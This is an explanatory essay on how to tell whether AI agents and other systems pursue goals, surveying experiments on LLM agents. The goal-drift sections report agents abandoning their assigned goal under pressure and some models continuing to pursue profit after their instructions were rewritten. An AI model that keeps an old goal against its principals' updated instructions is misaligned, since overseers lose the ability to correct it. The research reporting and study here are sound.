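This is the right kind of change, because it requires new means to the same end. But a non-significant difference doesn't prove that performance was equal. To show that, the researchers would have had to set a threshold for a negligible difference and show that the real one was below it. The effect sizes were all below 0.11, so any overall difference is probably small. The test also only detects differences that lean one way, so it could have found nothing even if the agent had done much better on half of the rotated grids and worse by the same amount on the other half.

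A more important limit is that the agent had no old route to give up, because the prompt contained only the current map. A rotated grid was just another grid. The 300 original grids already required many different routes, so success on them is much the same kind of evidence. The copies mainly add evidence that the agent doesn't depend on the goal being in a particular direction.

The researchers also did not block any routes during a run. They did try a version in which fog hid most of the map, so that walls appeared as the agent approached them. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes, except that it did not run into walls. The researchers left this version out of their main study because they could not tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

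### Why did the agent pick up a useless key?

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key. It reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now did nothing. The agent still succeeded in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key.

A third layout had two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. That suggests a preference for the key, but the table of results doesn't include the right comparison, which is how often the agent takes the same path when no key is there. The agent reached the goal slightly less often with the key present (71.4%) than without it (75.5%).

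Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained at length how keys open doors and stressed that the agent must get the key before opening one. An agent that over-applied those instructions would also collect useless keys. Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in an agent that earned rewards only for opening chests. They trained it where keys were scarce and tested it where there were twice as many keys as chests, and it collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

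### What did the model's internal states add?

A wrong move isn't always evidence that an agent lacks a goal, because the agent may have the wrong map, like Levine's pizza drone. To find out what map the model was using, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict something from a model's internal activity, in this case what each square contains.

Using activity from just before the model began to reason, the best general probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off, but it often missed walls. After the reasoning, accuracy in recovering the map fell from 75% to 60%. Another probe predicted the agent's next move correctly 42% of the time before the reasoning and 66% after it.

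The researchers then checked the agent's moves against the decoded maps. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. They may be right, but on most maps one or two of the four possible moves are right, so a wrong move will often be right on an inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also predicted the moves better overall, at about 87% against 82.5% for the decoded maps. The decoded maps did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes more moves count as right.

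A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers tested whether the model's move would change when they copied in internal activity from runs where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying one layer of the network never changed the move in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers they could copy changed it every time. So far, these results show that the information matters somewhere in the network, but not that the map the probes found guides the moves. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes using interventions to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one.

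### Do consistent preferences show a constant end?

Another way to study a model's goals is to ask what it would prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, by answering "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, so a model had to switch letters to choose the same outcome twice. A model that always answered "A" would be counted as indifferent between the two outcomes.

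They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible sets of answers do. In the largest models the figure was below 1%. The researchers also fitted a utility model, which gives each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ² and predicts that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

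where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. If x has a value of 1, y has a value of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. These predictions were more accurate for larger models.

The fitted values predict answers to questions the researchers held back, so this is more than repetition. But it only shows that the model's answers are consistent with each other. The model never has to bring about any of the outcomes, and a program with a stored ranking of the 500 outcomes would pass. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time, but this also tests only their answers, not whether they would act on them.

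Later work found the preferences less orderly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests a stricter condition. If a model chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, it should choose x over z at least 80% of the time. All the models tested violated this condition, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. No single ranking with random noise could explain the violations. They are still compatible with rare cycles, because a model that chose x over z only 60% of the time would violate the condition without creating a cycle.

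In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether stated preferences affect what models do. They first fitted utilities for seven models and could predict 94.4% of held-back choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that, if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges compared an entry written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome, without knowing which was which.

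This works much like the devaluation experiments on rats, since it changes the value of the outcome but not the work that leads to it. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time. They did respond to some consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor, even after the researchers removed outright refusals.

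So a model may consistently say that it prefers an outcome without working harder to get it. But the models may still have had the goal of writing a good essay, whatever the sponsor paid for, as the appeal to effort would also suggest.

### Does sticking to a goal under pressure count?

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given. Their agents managed investments for a simulated firm and were told either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget spent on suitable stocks, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

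In one test, the agents received emails and news reports that favoured the other goal. Agents told only to maximise profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Those also told to ignore emissions completely drifted much less.

Resisting this pressure is weak evidence of a constant goal. An angry email doesn't change how profitable a stock is, so an agent can pass by repeating what it did last quarter, as Arike and colleagues point out. Their second test is better because it required the agents to change what they did. The agents first had to pursue profit as a temporary step, for up to 64 rounds. To return to cutting emissions, they then had to stop buying the stocks they had been buying and sell the ones they held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of the temporary goal. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, although it sometimes failed to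 sell everything it should have.

The researchers replaced the drifting agents' earlier messages with random strings to see whether the agents were copying their own past behaviour. The more random strings an agent had in its record, the more it drifted. The researchers call this result only suggestive, because most of the correlations they checked were not statistically significant.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted for 30 rounds. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Staying on goal under pressure therefore did not show whether a model would correct a departure from its goal, which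 is what Nagel meant by persistence. The result also depends on the task, since most models recovered from the same kind of takeover in a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues rewrote the instructions after 15 rounds, replacing profit with low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched. It is hard to tell which models kept the same goal. An agent that keeps pursuing profit may have profit as its goal, or it may be repeating what is in its record. An agent that switches may have the goal of following its current instructions, like a delivery robot that goes to whatever room is on the label.

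### What do agents do when a tool stops working?

The closest counterpart to the crates in the corridor is an experiment in *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025). Agents answered 830 questions about databases by calling functions, which they had to find among 4,450. Every question had at least two solutions that used different functions. The researchers disabled the first suitable function an agent called and told the agent to try a different one. At least one other route to the answer stayed open.

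| Model | Correct, nothing disabled | Correct, first choice disabled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

For goal attribution, the successes matter more than the drop in accuracy that Wang and colleagues stress. An agent that could only repeat its first call would have answered almost no questions correctly, but these models, all now several generations old, answered more than a third. The message suggested trying something else but didn't name a function that would work. The failures are less informative, because more than half happened when the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When the researchers showed Qwen 2.5 only the three functions it needed, disabling one made little difference.

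In another test, agents had only functions that could not solve the problem. Llama 3.3 often gave up before its turns ran out, while Qwen 2.5 usually kept trying. Such persistence is poor evidence of a goal if the agent would continue in the same way whatever happened.

*When Tools Fail* (2026) separates temporary faults, which an agent can get past by trying again, from permanent ones, which force it to find another way or stop. It also separates faults that produce an error message from those that return a plausible but wrong result. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared these last two kinds. Six models carried out tasks such as booking travel and trading shares, and one tool call went wrong in each faulty run. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message, but in only 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported problems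 in 26.8% of runs without a fault. An agent that doesn't notice a fault has no reason to change its route, so its failure is weak evidence about its goal.

Kraishan counted an agent as having recovered if the task ended in exactly the same state as in the same model's run without a fault. But two runs without faults matched only 63.3% of the time. Either the agents often failed to reach their goal even when nothing was wrong, or the comparison included details that were not part of the goal. Compared with that baseline, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. Timeouts did not clearly reduce it, but each fault happened only once, so an agent could get past a timeout by repeating the same call.

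Agents can also learn to recover from tool failures. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and Dev (2025), in *PALADIN*, trained agents on more than 50,000 examples of such recoveries, and the agents' recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.86%. They kept about 95% of their recovery performance with tools they had not met in training, so they can't simply have memorised a detour for each tool, like the detours a programmer might have given the delivery robot.

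The table sorts the main tests by whether a system could pass by repeating what it had done or said before.

| Test | Could repetition be enough? | What it mainly tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moved coin (Langosco and colleagues) | No | Which end stays constant |
| Rotated grids (Arghal and colleagues) | No, but there was no old route to abandon | A constant end |
| Choices between outcomes (Mazeika and colleagues) | Yes, with a stored ranking | Consistent answers |
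| Preferred outcomes as rewards (Zhou and Ackerman) | No | Whether a stated preference guides action |
| Emails favouring another goal (Arike and colleagues) | Largely | Repeated actions |
| Return from a temporary goal (Arike and colleagues) | No | A constant end |
| Takeover from a drifting agent (Menon and colleagues) | No | Correction after a departure |
| Timeout (Kraishan) | Yes, if the agent calls again | Coping with a temporary fault |
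| First function disabled (Wang and colleagues) | No | A constant end reached by a new route |

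## Can a system have a goal and still fail the test?

Getting past the crates is some evidence that a robot has a goal, but a robot that stays behind them may have one too. Arghal and colleagues warn that an agent may consistently fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, not because it isn't pursuing the goal. Philosophers had already found this problem in Braithwaite's and Nagel's definitions. Tugby reports that the philosopher Lowell Nissen called these "trial and success" theories, because they identify goals from past successes and don't account for goals that a system never reaches.

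The obvious way to fix the test is to ask what the system would do in other circumstances, but this works for only some kinds of failure.

### One route, or no time to change it

Suppose crates block the only corridor in the delivery robot's building. The robot can't reach Room 12, even if that is its goal. An observer can open a second corridor and see whether the robot takes it. If it does, it probably had the same goal when the crates blocked its way. So the test has to cover what the robot would do if another route were open, as well as what it did.

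Rosenblueth and colleagues also give the example of a frog striking at a fly. Like their snake, the frog cannot correct its movement. *Shooting Mechanisms in Nature* describes what is probably the most common way for frogs to shoot out their tongues. The jaw drops rapidly, and the tongue travels under its own momentum for part of the strike.

Like the snake, a cuttlefish can still vary its aim from one strike to the next. *Visual Attack on the Moving Prey by Cuttlefish* reports that some cuttlefish, before they shoot out their tentacles, aim at where a shrimp is going to be. An observer can therefore still use the test by counting only perturbations that come early enough for the animal to respond.

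The observer should have an independent reason for such a limit, for example how long a signal takes to travel from the eye to the muscles. Otherwise, the observer could exclude every perturbation that a system can't handle, and even James's iron filings could pass the test.

### Looking for something that isn't there

Salmon return to the stream where they hatched, and Okasha considers one whose stream has dried up. This case raises the same problem for explaining goals by feedback as the keys left on the train. The salmon doesn't reach its goal by any route. It helps to ask what the salmon would have done if the stream had had water in it, because then it would have swum up it.

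*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises a similar problem for MEG, the measure of how well a goal predicts a system's choices. In a maze with no cheese, every path gets a mouse the same amount of cheese (none), so its score for pursuing cheese is 0 whether it is searching hard or wandering. An observer can tell the two apart by putting cheese in some mazes and seeing whether the mouse goes to it.

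Sometimes nobody can supply the missing object. For centuries people tried many ways to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and a straightedge. None could have worked, as Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882. An observer could still have identified their goal by showing them a convincing construction with a hidden mistake, because they would have stopped searching until someone pointed out the mistake.

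Hypothetical behaviour can also suggest too many goals. Tugby discusses Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole, but nothing comes out. The cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, but it would also go to a bowl of cream if someone put one down. Scheffler argues that such facts don't establish whether the cat is crouching for the mouse or the cream. An observer could narrow this down by sealing the hole while the cat watches. If the cat then leaves, it was probably waiting for something in the hole, because sealing the hole doesn't affect its chances of getting cream.

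### How much of its ability does a model use?

Lack of ability is harder to deal with, because an observer often can't supply what is missing. The less able a system is, the less its failure counts against its having a goal. The earlier calculation, in which a failure cut the odds of a goal almost fivefold, assumed a fairly able robot. If a less able robot with the same goal would get past the crates with probability 0.1, a failure multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95, so the observer learns almost nothing from it.

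*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate this. It defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measures it as

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_πc] − E[R_π₀])

R is how well the result serves the goal, for example the height of a tower when the model's goal is to build it as high as possible. E[R_π] is the model's average result, and E[R_π₀] is the average result of choosing at random. max E[R_πc] is the best average result that the model's capabilities, c, would allow. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its capabilities.

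The models worked in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In some tasks they had to measure the blocks. They could do so as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating heights |
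| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Choose such an arrangement and build it, with a 20% chance that any action is replaced by a random one | The same, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

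To estimate what a model could do in the information-gathering task, Everitt and colleagues recorded the errors it made when it only had to estimate a height. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added such errors to the true heights and chose the two blocks that looked tallest.

For example, suppose the blocks are 10, 9 and 8 centimetres tall. The possible towers are 19, 18 and 17 centimetres, so random choice gives an average of 18. Suppose that a model measures a block four times when that is its only task. With errors of that size it would find the best pair about 95% of the time and the second-best pair otherwise, which gives an average of 18.95. When it has to build a tower, however, it measures each block only once. It then builds the 19-centimetre tower about 77% of the time, the 18-centimetre one 19% of the time and the 17-centimetre one 4% of the time, for an average of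 18.73. Its score is

GD = (18.73 − 18) / (18.95 − 18) = 0.77

A second model measures each block once in both tasks. It builds towers as tall as the first model's but scores 1, because it does as well as its estimated ability allows. That score would be fair if the model couldn't have done better, but it could have measured again, so it may have made little effort in both tasks. Everitt and colleagues assume that a small subtask requires less goal-directedness than a long task. If a model also makes little effort on the subtasks, its score is too high.

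The measure also works only if the system has some ability to pursue its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move, and suggest that a measure adjusted for ability might in theory handle such cases. But for a stone, all three averages are the same, so the formula divides 0 by 0.

Varying the means does raise a model's score on this measure. A model that always stacked the first block on the second would score about 0, because the heights are random and a fixed choice would do no better than chance.

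The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on information gathering and the combined task were small enough that they might be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built the towers without remeasuring.

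Models with high scores did not always get good results. On the plan-and-execute task, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes but scored high because they used nearly all of their ability. The GPT-4 models scored lower because they could build a given arrangement almost perfectly but did no better than the others when they also had to choose the arrangement.

Conversation length can't fully explain the low scores. Long conversations can make models perform worse, but the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same subtasks in one long conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" also improved its towers, though not to the level that its abilities allowed. A model with a low score may still have goals. Its training may have taught it to keep answers short or finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring every block many times.

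*GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, notes that the best models already scored above 95%, so these tasks can show little about whether later models are more goal-directed. It adds that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks.

### Does a bad chess player want to win less?

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the ends people intend, also try to separate competence from goal-directedness. Their work associates goal-directedness with five properties:

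- Only some outcomes count as goals, since otherwise any behaviour would be pursuing something.
- Naming the goal helps to explain and predict what the system does.
- The system adapts to changes in its surroundings so that it keeps pursuing the goal, which they call generalization.
- The system takes the long-term consequences of its actions into account.
- The system moves towards the goal efficiently.

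The fourth property matters mainly in AI safety, where the worst scenarios involve long-term plans. A psychologist would call a rat goal-directed even if it pressed a lever for immediate food.

Competence can mean the ability to reach a goal in many circumstances or to move towards it efficiently. Researchers usually expect more goal-directed systems to be more efficient, but they require only that a system can reach its goal in enough circumstances for an observer to recognise the goal. On Dennett's view, a bad chess player wants to win, as a good one does, but has different beliefs about the position. Her moves may be efficient given those beliefs and still lose the game.

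Generalization seems to depend on competence, because a system can adapt only as far as its abilities allow. A novice chess player who loses her queen may look for another way to win and not find one. She changes her means in response to the loss but doesn't reach the same outcome. For generalization to be a sign of goal-directedness rather than skill, it has to include failed attempts like hers.

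### What if the agent gives up?

Nissen imagined a man who wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. In Tugby's similar version of Scheffler's cat, the owner offers the cat salmon just as the mouse appears, and the cat loses interest in the mouse. Both had the goal until a change in circumstances removed it, so what they would do after the change is weak evidence of what they wanted before it.

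One fix is to ask what the cat would do if its motives stayed the same. David Lewis proposed a similar fix for properties such as fragility. Asking this might work as part of a definition, but an observer who doesn't yet know the cat's motives can't easily hold them constant.

A bird of prey might want to kill but only ever wound its target, an example Tugby takes from the philosopher Douglas Ehring. The bird's motives never change, yet its behaviour suggests that wounding is its goal. Woodfield considered adding the condition that the system would reach its end if there were no obstacles. But if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, this is true of every system and every outcome. To call a glass fragile, some philosophers require only that it would break in a suitable proportion of cases. An observer could treat goals in the same way, but would have to decide which cases to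 include and what proportion is enough.

Persistence also comes in degrees. In another of Everitt and colleagues' tests, a model had to build a tower from 15 blocks, but the tower fell when it reached a certain height, and the model could then give up or start again. Except for the Gemini models, the models ranked in much the same order on willingness to rebuild as on their main scores. Persistence can be mechanical, though. When estimating heights, the weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement.

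An agent's goals can also shift gradually, causing only subtle changes in behaviour, as Arike, Donoway and colleagues note in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. Anyone who attributes a goal to an agent therefore has to specify when the agent had it. If an agent pursued profit in the morning and dropped that goal at noon, failing a test for it in the afternoon doesn't show that the agent lacked the goal in the morning.

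### When the act itself is the end

Suppose a groom's goal is to recite a vow word for word. He has no other route to it, because the goal is to say those exact words. But he can still vary how he says them. Unlike a recording, he speaks louder if a plane flies over and starts the sentence again if he stumbles.

A goal can be so narrow that only one action would achieve it, such as raising one finger in a particular way right now. In that case, asking what other means someone would use doesn't help show whether they have the goal.

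Counting every act as its own goal would be too permissive, because even a doorbell would then have the goal of ringing. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else.

Changing what an act is worth can give better evidence of a goal, even when the system has only one way to act. If the bride walks out before the vow, the groom will probably not recite it, but a recording of the vow would keep playing. The devaluation experiments with rats use the same approach.

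### Necessary, or only evidence?

A system can have a goal without reaching it by different routes. The salmon at the dry stream bed and the bird that only wounds its prey both have goals that they fail to reach. These cases fit well with Okasha's distinction between what makes a process goal-directed and how people can tell that it is. Tugby explores the similar idea that what a system would do is a symptom of its goal, not what makes it have one.

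But an observer often needs to see a system use varied means as evidence that it has a goal. People are confident about the salmon because they have seen other salmon find their streams, and about the groom because they know what weddings are for. The example stipulates that the bird has the goal of killing. Nobody has that kind of background knowledge about a new AI system that always fails, or always does the same thing. An observer can open another route, estimate the system's abilities or change what the outcome is worth to it. If none of these is possible, the observer can't tell from the behaviour whether the system has a goal.

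## What does passing the test leave undecided?

If a system has got past several different obstacles, and no stored detour or simple rule seems able to explain how, an observer can be fairly confident that some goal explains its behaviour. The observer may still not know which goal, or what inside the system produces the behaviour.

### Light, oxygen or safety?

Several outcomes that could each be the goal can stay constant together, as in Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton. The plankton sink when sunlight gets stronger and rise when it weakens, so the light around them changes less than it would at a fixed depth. Oxygen varies with sunlight, and fish that hunt by sight find it harder to see plankton in dim water, so the same movements may also steady the plankton's oxygen supply and keep them safer from fish. Someone who only watches the pond can't tell which of these outcomes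 is the plankton's goal.

Wright's own answer was that the plankton pursue constant light. An experimenter can test this by changing light and oxygen separately, much as moving the coin showed what the CoinRun agent was pursuing. In a tank where a lamp sets the light and a pump sets the oxygen at each depth, brightening the lamp alone should make the plankton sink if they pursue constant light and stay where they are if they pursue constant oxygen. Changing the oxygen alone should make them move only if they pursue constant oxygen.

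The lamp experiment is less decisive about whether the plankton are pursuing safety. They might use dim light as a sign that fish can't see them. They would then follow the lamp even in a tank without fish, just as the delivery robot follows an out-of-date label. The experimenter could check this by keeping the lamp steady and adding another sign of danger, such as the smell of fish. If the plankton sink, they are pursuing more than constant light. If only light ever moves them, safety may explain why the behaviour evolved, but calling it their goal doesn't improve any prediction.

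Sometimes achieving one possible goal brings about another. Eating cheese relieves a mouse's hunger, for example, so both happen on every successful run. Okasha suspects that picking out "the" goal from such a causal chain is partly a matter of convention. But an experimenter can still separate the two by feeding the mouse something else first, much as in the devaluation experiments on rats, and seeing whether it still runs to the cheese.

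### How loosely can an observer describe the end?

Any system reaches the same outcome every time if the observer describes the outcome loosely enough. Suppose a robot picks one of a building's 100 rooms at random each morning and leaves a parcel there. The robot rarely achieves the outcome "a parcel is in Room 12", but an observer who describes the outcome as "a parcel is in a room" will see it achieved every day.

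A loose description makes success weak evidence. If a share q of the rooms fits the description, a robot that chooses at random succeeds with probability q. A robot that pursues the end succeeds with probability 1 at most. One success therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the end, compared with random choice, by no more than 1/q:

| Description of the end | Rooms that fit | Largest possible factor |
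| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching Room 12 | 1 | 100 |
| Reaching a room on the third floor | 20 | 5 |
| Reaching a room on the east side | 50 | 2 |
| Reaching a room | 100 | 1 |

The observer also has to choose the description of the goal before watching. Suppose the random robot visits ten different rooms in ten mornings, and the observer then says its goal was to reach one of those ten. These ten successes are no evidence of a goal, because the observer could have made such a list for any robot. Yet since a tenth of all the rooms are on the list, the formula would seem to give a factor of 10 for each morning, or ten billion in all.

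### Is there an objective measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their technical objections, they imagine a mouse that wants to reach a black hole. The black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so pursuit looks the same as wandering. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that their measure, MEG, gives a score of 0 for any outcome a system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that whether the mouse affects the outcome depends on how the observer sets up the model, because the mouse's choices do lead to different positions, even if all of them are equally good.

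They think these cases are fixable. Deciding how specifically to describe a goal is harder. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any cheese. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later, or it may only want to stop being hungry. In general, an observer has to distinguish a goal with conditions p₁ to pₙ from one that also includes pₙ₊₁. Ten optional conditions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate goals, and an observer can always think of another condition.

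MEG also treats the system as a single agent in surroundings that don't respond to it. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. There are methods for working this out, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

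Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that systems can pursue the same goal in so many ways internally that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. One method of reading small networks is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. An observer could probably have identified each network's task by giving it examples from both and seeing which it sorted correctly.

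They think a score like MEG shows only how well a model fits a system. They don't reject such scores, but because of this limit they want researchers to state the model's assumptions and to watch agents in realistic simulations as well.

Defenders of measurement can accept much of this. A car's speed depends on the reference point, but two people who choose the same one get the same answer. Likewise, two observers who apply MEG to the same mouse, with the same candidate end and the same model of the maze, will get the same score. The example of the two competing mice shows that a score can be hard to calculate, but there may still be a correct one. An observer also doesn't need to settle every possible condition. Whether a mouse would be satisfied with legal ownership of the cheese matters only if someone might offer it that. But these replies leave open which candidate ends to compare, and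 even if one end scores high, another that nobody thought to test might score just as high.

### What can an observer learn by choosing the surroundings?

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) showed how far an observer can narrow down an agent's goals by experiment. Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour to infer its *reward function*, which assigns each state a number for how much the agent values it. Many reward functions usually fit what an agent does in one environment.

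Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what the agent does. The rest depends on the environment. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, an agent always takes a shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on the way. The observer can move the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent now goes to y, it values both squares, and the observer can learn something from the distances about how much.

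Amin and Singh then considered an observer who can arrange the environment in any way. The observer finds the state an agent values most by offering the agent choices between pairs of states, with many pairs in one experiment. Each experiment halves the number of candidates, so with 64 states it takes six experiments to find the best state and six more to find the worst. The observer then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds to find where the agent is indifferent. Seven more experiments, each halving the range of possible values, determine every state's value to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), for a total of 19 experiments. In general, the number grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the observer will accept.

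Real observers have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best analysis misjudged some square's value by more than 5. They got good results by repeatedly choosing new mazes that would rule out as many reward functions as possible. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to remove the ambiguity, aiming to predict behaviour on new ones.

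These results assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, and they can't establish that it has a goal. If an agent values all states equally, every action is optimal for it. No number of experiments can rule out this possibility, and Amin and Singh's method sets it aside.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Bellot, Richens and Everitt, reaches a less encouraging result on a different question. They assume that the observer already knows what the agent values, and ask what the agent will do in surroundings where nobody has watched it. The agent chooses whatever is best according to its own model of causes and effects. This model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the original surroundings, but the observer can't see the model.

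In the main example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure is at one of two levels. At first, 40% of patients are at level 1. Treatment B works for all of these patients and A works for half of them. Then another drug puts everyone at level 1. The system has no data on how the other 60% respond to either treatment at that level, so the observer can't tell what it predicts.

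Across all patients, the known 40% give B an advantage of 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The other 60% could change this by up to 0.6 in either direction. The system may believe that B's advantage is anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out its choosing either treatment. If only 10% of patients had been at the other level, and the known patients still gave B an advantage of 0.2, the range would have been 0.1 to 0.3, and the observer could have been sure that the system would not choose A.

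Bellot and colleagues give exact conditions for when an observer can rule out a decision after a known change. If the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision. The range of B's possible advantage in the original example also widens if the system values something that merely tends to accompany recovery. If that outcome occurs in at least 90% of recoveries, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. With no known connection between the two outcomes, it is −1 to 1.

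| | Amin and Singh | Bellot and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the observer wants to know | What the agent values | What it will do in new surroundings |
| What the observer already knows | How each environment works | What the agent values, and how it acted before |
| Main assumption about the agent | It acts optimally in every environment | It acts optimally by its own model, which was accurate in the original surroundings |
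| Result | A few well-chosen environments are enough | Often several decisions remain possible |

The results are compatible, because each paper assumes that the observer knows what the other treats as unknown. Amin and Singh assume that the agent never acts on a false belief, and Bellot and colleagues assume in their main results that the observer knows what the agent values. An observer of a real AI agent usually knows neither its values nor its beliefs for certain. Both papers still support experimenting with the agent's surroundings. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing an agent in several environments can narrow down what it might do next.

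### Could a list of answers pass every test?

An observer may know which goal a system pursues but not how it pursues it. For example, the *Portia* spider might plan its detours or follow a visual rule with some memory. In the extreme case, a system has a stored response to every situation.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described such a machine for conversation. Programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's replies make sense. The list is finite because people can type only so many different strings of letters in an hour. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next sentence. It would hold a sensible conversation for the hour whatever anyone typed, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence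 of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

Block extends the idea to a robot by assuming that its senses, like a digital camera, can register only finitely many inputs. A delivery robot could use a table that lists the movements leading to Room 12 for every pattern of blocked corridors. It would get past the crates, the locked door and any other obstacle an observer might think of. But it would never work out a route, because the programmers had already done so for every case.

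The size of the table is the main difficulty. If each corridor is either open or blocked, a building with 20 corridors has 2²⁰ possible patterns, or just over a million. Each additional corridor doubles the number, so 30 corridors give about a billion. A program that searches a map for an open route needs only a list of the corridors and the same search procedure, however many patterns there are.

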